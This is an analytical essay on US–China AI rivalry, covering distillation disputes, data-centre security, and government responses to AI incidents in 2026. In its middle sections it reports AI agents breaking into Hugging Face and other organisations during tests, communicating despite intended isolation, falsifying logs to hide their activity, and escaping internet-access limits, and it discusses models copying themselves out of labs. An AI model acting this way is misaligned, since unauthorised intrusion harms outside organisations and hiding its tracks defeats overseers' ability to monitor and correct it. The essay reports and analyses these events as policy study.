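China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

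The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, but the dispute is about permission, which the ministry does not address in its argument. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for one of its models. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas the American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of using false accounts and breaking the terms of service.

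The published figures are better evidence that someone queried the models on a large scale than of how much anyone gained. They come from the companies that made the complaints, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. If each of the 16 million exchanges held 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it initially trained its V3 model. Distillation on that scale could not replace initial training, but it could matter a great deal in the final stages, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write software.

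Evidence of the Chinese state's role is weaker. The advisory says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but does not say that Beijing directed them. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also cite the scale of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. Scale alone is weak evidence of a state plan, because a company short of chips has a commercial reason to distil its rivals' models whatever its government wants.

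Distillation probably narrows a lead less than weight theft does. The student model learns from a product already on sale, so it tends to lag behind the model it copies. Anthropic said the later attacks targeted its generally available models, which would leave its most restricted ones out of reach. Kratsios doubted that abilities gained through distillation would last as American companies got better at stopping it.

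### What Washington has done

The government has responded to distillation mainly by offering American companies help. Kratsios promised to share information about attacks with them, help them coordinate their defences and work with them on best practices, according to Security Management. The September advisory partly fulfilled the promise to share information. Lawfare doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese laboratories, but sharing information addresses a real weakness, because a customer who spreads requests over several American companies may look harmless to each of them.

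Officials have begun to carry out the part of the 2025 AI Action Plan that deals with secure data centres. In July, a year after the plan, NIST published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The programme of a NIST (2026) workshop included talks on RAND's level 3 and on the task force's level 5 standard, so the agency has heard the case for stricter security.

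Older standards leave gaps that a spy could use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* gives the example of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during a long training run in case machines fail. These copies are portable, and existing standards don't adequately specify who may access them. The paper adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the amount of data that AI systems move, and that few standards outside classified work cover the electronic signals that equipment gives off.

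Legal duties to protect models remain narrow, and neither California's disclosure law nor the security rules that Congress ordered the Pentagon to write require a commercial laboratory to reach any of RAND's security levels. The government's strongest public action has been against distillation, which companies can detect in their own records, although an undetected theft of model weights would help a rival more.

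An agreement with China on distillation would be difficult. The Straits Times points out that the two governments would have to define improper distillation and find a way to gather evidence of it. They would then need access to records that companies on both sides treat as secret.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Tight security can make AI safety work harder. Under the task force's design, anyone who studies a model's weights directly, as interpretability researchers do, must work inside an enclave and use only code that has passed tests and carries an approved signature. A university researcher with a new idea might wait months to try it. The staff with the most access would also face close monitoring and restrictions after they left, which could discourage them from reporting a danger.

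*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a related research question: whether security might do harm by hiding AI projects from other countries. If Chinese officials cannot see what an American laboratory is doing, they may assume the worst and speed up their own work, as in the security dilemma. British testers apparently had to wait for American permission to examine new models, which suggests that allies can be shut out too.

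However, much outside testing doesn't require a copy of the weights. Testers can check whether a model will help with a cyberattack by questioning it through a controlled connection while the weights stay in the enclave. Security against theft also helps contain the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as a kind of disloyal insider, and expect most defences against spies to work against it too.

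Strong security may make an international agreement easier to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could monitor how a model is used only if its weights stay in a small number of known data centres, because a single stolen copy could run anywhere. The other side would need proof that the weights were safe even from the laboratory's own staff. The laboratory would therefore have to show inspectors enough of its defences to earn their trust, without revealing to a rival how to break in.

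## The incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Until then, officials who put speed first could treat loss of control as only a prediction. Over the next five months they had to deal with real cases, and their decisions show whether a visible danger was enough to make them give security a higher priority.

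### What the agents did

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, during an exercise meant to measure the agents' hacking skills. A week later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their activity. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the exercise was scored.

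Australia later said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had breached a government health data portal. No American official had ordered the breach.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. It blamed faulty test settings. In September it disclosed a fourth case. A company in a hurry is more likely to make such mistakes, but companies without competitors make them too, so the AI race did not necessarily cause these incidents.

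### Pauses, and releases between them

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cyberattack abilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full hacking abilities.

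In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. The company had disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past limits on internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

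Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted hacking tests involving outside systems and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It still released new models on 1 and 22 September.

These pauses are the best evidence that the incidents changed priorities, because the companies gave up time and, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, a product. But even if all progress had stopped, a two-week pause would have shortened the American lead of six to nine months by only 5 to 8 percent. The companies also had commercial reasons for caution, since few customers would want an agent that might attack someone else's network.

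### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate how fast they advanced, and he wanted governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

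Evaluators can start work without Beijing's agreement. Coordinating the pace of development is harder because, by Amodei's own condition, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He therefore accepted part of the race argument, but he disagreed with the White House about how to use the lead and wanted to use it partly for safety.

Trump replied the next day, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By 14 September he had also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. David Sacks objected that the United States and China did not trust each other and had no way to verify what the other was doing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

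Trump's slogan describes a prisoner's dilemma, which inspections alone would not solve. Sacks objected to the lack of verification, which inspections could provide, so his argument leaves room for an agreement. An official who shared this objection but still wanted to reduce the danger would have reason to work on ways of checking what Chinese laboratories do.

Some of the pressure for binding rules came from the developers. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. A national rule might also spare the companies from following a different law in each state, so safety was probably not OpenAI's only motive.

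### The White House Accord

Trump's main domestic response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence", or SI, had become his preferred name for all AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI.

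An auditor can find faults that a company's own staff overlook or would rather not report. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not enforceable in court. Biden's 2023 order had at least obliged developers to send their test results to the government. Under the accord, a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. His displeasure may be a serious risk for companies that want government contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, but that depends on what the president cares about at the time.

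On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Choosing an intelligence chief fits the earlier decision to give the NSA, rather than CAISI, the leading role in judging which models are dangerous.

Investigators can demand more than the accord requires. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers across the industry. Axios reported that this work had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incidents are a less likely reason for it than for Hawley's inquiry.

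### Two accounts of one agreement

While Trump was rejecting guardrails at home, his officials were negotiating with China about AI accidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. At talks on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

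China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the discussion was part of consultations on the economy and trade, and UDN counts it as the first round of the AI dialogue. Including AI in these consultations made it part of talks that both leaders already valued, but also exposed it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

The two presidents approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel during the visit, which ended on 25 September. Their governments then published similar but not identical accounts. The table uses the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), and the official Chinese list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

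| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
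| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not on the list |

The two texts use different names but probably cover the same events, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI. A channel limited to superintelligence in the technical sense would have nothing to report yet.

The texts' omissions are more important. Stan notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese list is no more specific.

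The leaders also described the purpose of their talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's phrase does not commit China to any specific action, but it does not fit Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave super intelligence alone.

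CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, welcomed dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The administration was willing to exchange warnings with China but did not want an outside body to decide what American companies could do.

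### What a warning channel would need

Supporters of the channel want it to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure as they had got into Hugging Face. The country whose company was responsible would have to convince the other that it had not attacked on purpose. This is the security dilemma on a short timescale, because the victim might have only hours to judge the other country's intentions.

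It is easy to send a message saying "this was an accident", and a government that had attacked on purpose would send it too, so the channel would work better if the sender could add evidence, such as details of the test the agents had been running and proof that the company had shut them down. But this evidence could show a rival how an American laboratory tests its models or where a Chinese network is weak. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

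Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and technical staff would have to run the channel. He thought an obvious trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country.

Kyle Chan, a specialist at Brookings, would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That might exclude the Australian case, where the agent got into a portal without any reported injury or large loss. Triolo's threshold would include it if the portal were American or Chinese. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and wants both leaders to be told quickly of any case that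 involves nuclear command systems.

The reporting duties that Triolo describes are only partly in place. China requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but American federal law has no general equivalent for AI developers, and reports under California's law go to the state. Bessent could therefore have a working line to Beijing and still learn of an American accident from the newspapers. Washington could fix this with a domestic reporting rule. Competition with China is little reason to refuse one, since it would not slow any company's training or require trust in China.

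### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent explained the policy to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said both countries expected to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also said their interests would not always coincide.

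An exchange of testing methods would be the first shared safety work to result from the incidents. It would be an odd arrangement, since neither government requires its own developers to test frontier models for loss of control before release. Officials could still learn from each other's mistakes, and they would reveal less by describing how to test a model than how to train one.

HeadTopics also reports that in September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is unusually direct evidence of the race's influence, and it is better than a later explanation from officials because he gave the reason at the time of the decision. It is still only his stated reason, and he had opposed rules for AI before the incidents.

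Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The day before, Xi had asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi asked Trump for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

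Trump told the APEC leaders that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful handling. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The newspaper also reports his repeated warnings that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

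He sounded more flexible on the way home. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). At the White House the next day he announced "joint guardrails" with China and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". In the Fox interview he argued for limiting regulation to protect investors' money, not to compete with China. A president with that concern would resist expensive rules even if no Chinese company were close behind.

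Chan thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, which agrees with Armstrong's model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He suggested that September's modest results might be nearly the most the relationship could allow. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

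### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the strongest claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

Those two statements differ in scope. A drone's choice of which vehicle to strike is a military decision, but few commanders would call the strike a major military action. The word "involved" is also vague. If an officer counts as involved by launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets, the Pentagon would have to change little, because its directive on autonomous weapons already allows that in some circumstances.

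The agreement also did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's account with one from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua reported the much broader idea that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and the passage Rediff quotes does not mention military decisions. The public evidence for a military commitment is therefore mostly one American official's description. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments announced it.

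Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but wants a clear list of the decisions that people must make. Without one, he told VOA, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would still be involved but might add nothing to the decision. Liao also wants specialists to work out specific scenarios in which an AI error could start or widen a war.

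Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right that two rivals can accept a limit that applies to both, especially one that demands little of them. He also told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead because any SI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. The claim is wrong as he put it, because the best-known intrusions of the summer came from American laboratories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Criminals may well prefer Chinese models that they can download and alter.

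### What had started by late November

UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing its agenda within their trade talks. The incident channel was less advanced. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still spoke of it as something the two countries were establishing, and The Straits Times described the Shenzhen meeting as an attempt to bring the idea closer to completion.

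Such a step can take the two governments a long time even when both want it. The White House said in September that a new Board of Trade with China had begun operating, but China's commerce ministry gave 13 November as the date of the board's first meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Military contacts were further along because they used older arrangements. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Officers could use these channels to warn the other side about a military AI system, but if an accident happened at a company, someone would first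 have to tell them about it.

The calm between the two countries was also fragile. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Days before Shenzhen, Washington had announced its limit on renting American chips to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Xi was being warm towards Trump to stop further controls. If so, Beijing may have offered to cooperate on AI safety partly for the same reason.

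### Which steps bind anyone

| Step after July 2026 | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company, for itself |
| Outside evaluators inside both companies | The same |
| White House Accord | No court or regulator |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Neither side has published any duty to report |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Nobody, without a written text |
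| Limit on renting American chips to Chinese companies | The Commerce Department, through licences |

The chip rule is the only binding step in the table. As the race models predict, it restrains the rival rather than the companies whose AI models caused the incidents. But the rule followed the Nvidia scandal, not the incidents, and it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

Companies did give security more priority, at least for some weeks at a time. OpenAI gave up a release and Anthropic promised outsiders a place in its offices, even though both believed that Chinese developers were less than a year behind. Several Chinese companies also became more open about their safety tests that autumn. The two governments also agreed to the incident channel while calling each other rivals, and rivalry makes an accident that looks like an attack more dangerous.

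Washington refused to impose compulsory rules on frontier developers, and Trump cited keeping the American lead as one of his reasons. He also objected to global regulation and to losses for investors, and those objections would apply to some of the same rules even if the US were not competing with China. Neither applies to a federal duty to report serious incidents, which would cost developers little and is necessary for the channel with Beijing to work.

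Pressure on Congress was still growing in late November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on 22 November that people might not be able to control systems far more intelligent than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Frudd notes that two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, one on human responsibility for military AI and the other on protecting soldiers' skills, had not passed. The first would make human responsibility, which Trump and Xi had discussed in Shenzhen, a legal duty for American forces whether or not China adopted a similar one.

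## Is competition between states the cause?

In September 2026, President Trump was reportedly reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. This is a version of a common argument that a country has to loosen its safeguards or its rival will win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later".

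Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are competing. He asks whether loosening safeguards helps the country that does it, and finds that it can help only if three things are true:

1. Extra speed now can produce a lead that lasts.
2. Safeguards slow development enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead adds more to national security than careless deployment takes away.

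He rejects all three. But governments can act on a bad argument, so even if he is right, the argument may still explain what they do.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence is how fast Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones on tests. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. He thinks AI spreads quickly because costs fall, many developers publish their models, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Running a model of a given quality cost about 1/280 as much in October 2024 as it had two years earlier.

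Even so, later estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. That lead is small given how much more computing power the United States has. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast, the defence specialist Colin Kahl estimates that 75 percent of the world's most advanced AI computing power is in the United States or run by American companies, against about 15 percent for China. If leads are this short, losing one is less disastrous, because the loser can hope to catch up just as fast.

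The best reply to Abiri is that the future may be different. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. Each generation would then build the next one faster, and a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Rendall and colleagues think this process may have begun, because AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering.

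A simple calculation shows why supporters of this doctrine care about a few months. Suppose the amount of useful work a country's AI can do doubles every T months, and a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader can then do

2^(L/T)

times as much as the rival. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of twelve months, that is 1.4 times as much. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean 64 times as much, and a two-month pause by the leader would cut this to 16.

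The calculation assumes that the rival cannot catch up by stealing or copying the leader's work, and that shortages of chips and electricity do not slow the leader. Amadori and colleagues point out that the leader must also be able to control its AI. Progress fast enough to make a lead permanent would leave very little time to discover that a system was out of control. Anyone who wants to drop safeguards to gain a permanent lead therefore needs good reason to believe that control will be easy.

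### How much speed safeguards cost

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator lets selected firms try out new products under supervision, which reportedly cut their authorisation time by 40 percent. In a 1992 reform, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration more resources and fixed deadlines. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

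These examples compare a good procedure with a worse one rather than with none. Even the faster drug review takes longer than the American lead over China. Abiri also cites a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, although the survey was about digital assets. Some of his other examples support his opponents' case. Baidu waited roughly six months for its chatbot's Chinese security assessment in 2023, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

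Safeguards differ in how much they slow AI development. California's law on frontier developers imposes no waiting period. A 30-day review before release, like the one Trump's order of June 2026 invites developers to accept, postpones each model by up to 30 days, but the delays do not add up if the developer works on the next model in the meantime. A halt in training delays everything that follows. An official who cites China as a reason to reject all three is not weighing how much each would slow developers.

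### What the speed buys

Abiri divides the dangers into three periods, starting with forged media and cyberattacks. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. He expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build within a few years, and he fears that systems people cannot control will come later. The remedies he discusses include labels that record where a picture came from, checks on DNA orders, and tests of AI systems before release. Companies have little reason to adopt these measures widely without rules, and developing AI faster does not put them in place.

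If AI spreads as quickly as he claims, American rules cannot keep dangerous abilities from a foreign army or a criminal who downloads a Chinese model. Rules for American developers can still delay the spread of these abilities, because American models usually have them first. Some safeguards also work no matter who built the model. For example, a company that screens DNA orders may stop a dangerous customer even if a Chinese chatbot gave the instructions.

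Advocates of speed have three further arguments, all about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Abiri answers each of them:

- Democracies should build AGI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that others will soon obtain and alter whatever democracies build. One of his examples is wrong. He writes that Llama 3 leaked within days, but the report he cites is about Meta's first Llama model, in 2023.
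- Researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Abiri answers that they already have such models and still cannot fix the faults. He adds that strict rules need not stop research. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA, and 33 years later nobody had reported a hazard to public health. But those biologists were not racing a hostile state.
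- Safety discoveries help everyone, so a cautious country pays for research that its rivals use for free. Abiri responds that early rules have benefited the countries that adopted them, and points to the treaty banning chemical weapons. That comparison is weak, because few governments thought chemical weapons would decide who dominated the world.

### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the case for this view. To race for AGI, the Chinese government would need to pool the country's scattered computing power, and it has made no concerted move to do so. In its five-year plan of March 2026, it promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that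 say they want AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long judged a technology by what it can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A published plan would not mention a secret programme, and Zhipu may have raised less because capital and chips are scarce in China, not because it is less ambitious. The absence of any move to pool computing power is better evidence, since transferring that many chips would be hard to hide. Amadori and colleagues quote even Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He worries that the story could come true because people believe it.

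There is a little evidence that American talk of a race already affects China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who argue for guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it describes how such talk could weaken safety there.

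*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) denies that there is an arms race but warns that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and that the real competition between armed forces is over who can adopt it successfully. The Pentagon's 2027 request for unmanned systems may have raised that share.

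Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs (also featured by CNAS, 2019) that the real danger for each country was a general rush to deploy unsafe systems, not falling behind. He still takes national power seriously. In a later article, excerpted by CNAS (2021), he describes how economic advantages turned into military power until, by 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. He told TIME that his concern about AI accidents is a minority view among national security specialists, who tend to put staying ahead first.

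People can have reason to fear a Chinese lead in AI without proof that Beijing is racing for AGI. Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under President Biden, points out that China has already planted malware in American infrastructure, probably for use in a war. It also claims territory in ways that conflict with American commitments to allies. He also fears that Chinese models would spread the Communist Party's values abroad. Better AI would help China do all of this, whatever its current plans are. But people who fear a Chinese lead can still support safeguards. Kahl himself wants to avoid a race to the bottom, and he thinks a policy of driving China's government to collapse would be "infeasible and probably reckless".

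The same is true of the "entente" that Dario Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would build up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic, and use its stronger military to confront those that did not. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would remain dominant permanently. His 2026 proposals would use part of the lead for safety, so he does not treat speed as the only aim.

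The plan could give China a strong reason to speed up its AI development if its leader learned that the coalition meant to use its lead to transform or outgun his government. Rendall and colleagues add that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain decisive power. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed country doing so over AI while superintelligence is still theoretical, but easier to imagine if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

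### The missile gap

The "missile gap" shows that a false estimate can lead a government to spend money. Khrushchev's boasts had encouraged Americans to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy thought it was much smaller.

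American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The earlier, false estimate had helped start a build-up that continued after officials knew the truth. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

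Claims about Chinese AI have also come from people with something to sell. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

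The missile gap shows the value of independent measurement. Satellite photographs let Washington check Soviet strength without trusting Moscow or the Air Force. The episode does not prove that the Soviet threat was imaginary, and the Soviet Union later built a very large missile force. Tests of published Chinese models provide a similar independent check today, but they don't cover unreleased models or reveal Beijing's plans.

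### Competition between companies

Kahl says people in Silicon Valley ask which company will win the race, while people in Washington ask which country will. Abiri cites a study in which two CNAS researchers, Drexel and Withers, found that competition around ChatGPT had pushed companies to compromise their own safety standards.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which fits this explanation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could be OpenAI or Google as easily as DeepSeek. Since Anthropic's closest competitors were American, the new condition would have the same effect if no Chinese developer existed.

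It is hard to tell whether competition between states caused Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons. Google wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition. Its managers may have meant this, but dropping the pledge also opened a market to the company.

Competition between companies and competition between states can combine to speed up AI development. If American developers are rushing to beat one another, a national safety rule could slow them down, but officials may reject it because of competition with China.

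### Lobbyists and the Chinese threat

Companies used China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. The lobbying may have influenced him, but his explanation does not show that fear of China did.

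OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, according to Transformer. It cited China in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. It is hard to tell which requests the rivalry explains when a company gives the same reason for all of them.

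The campaigns have since grown. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who support the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own and funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the race with China.

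Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That overstates the power of invoking China, which did not save the federal ban on state AI laws in the Senate. The spending shows that companies expect the argument to work, but not that it has changed any votes.

Some politicians would oppose regulation even without competition between states. On 27 January 2025 David Sacks wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety, but Republicans had promised to revoke it months before R1 came out.

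### Who gains from each account

Several people who call for a race have a financial interest in one. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic would face weaker competitors if China had fewer chips. Kahl has no such interest, but he served in the administration that first restricted chip sales.

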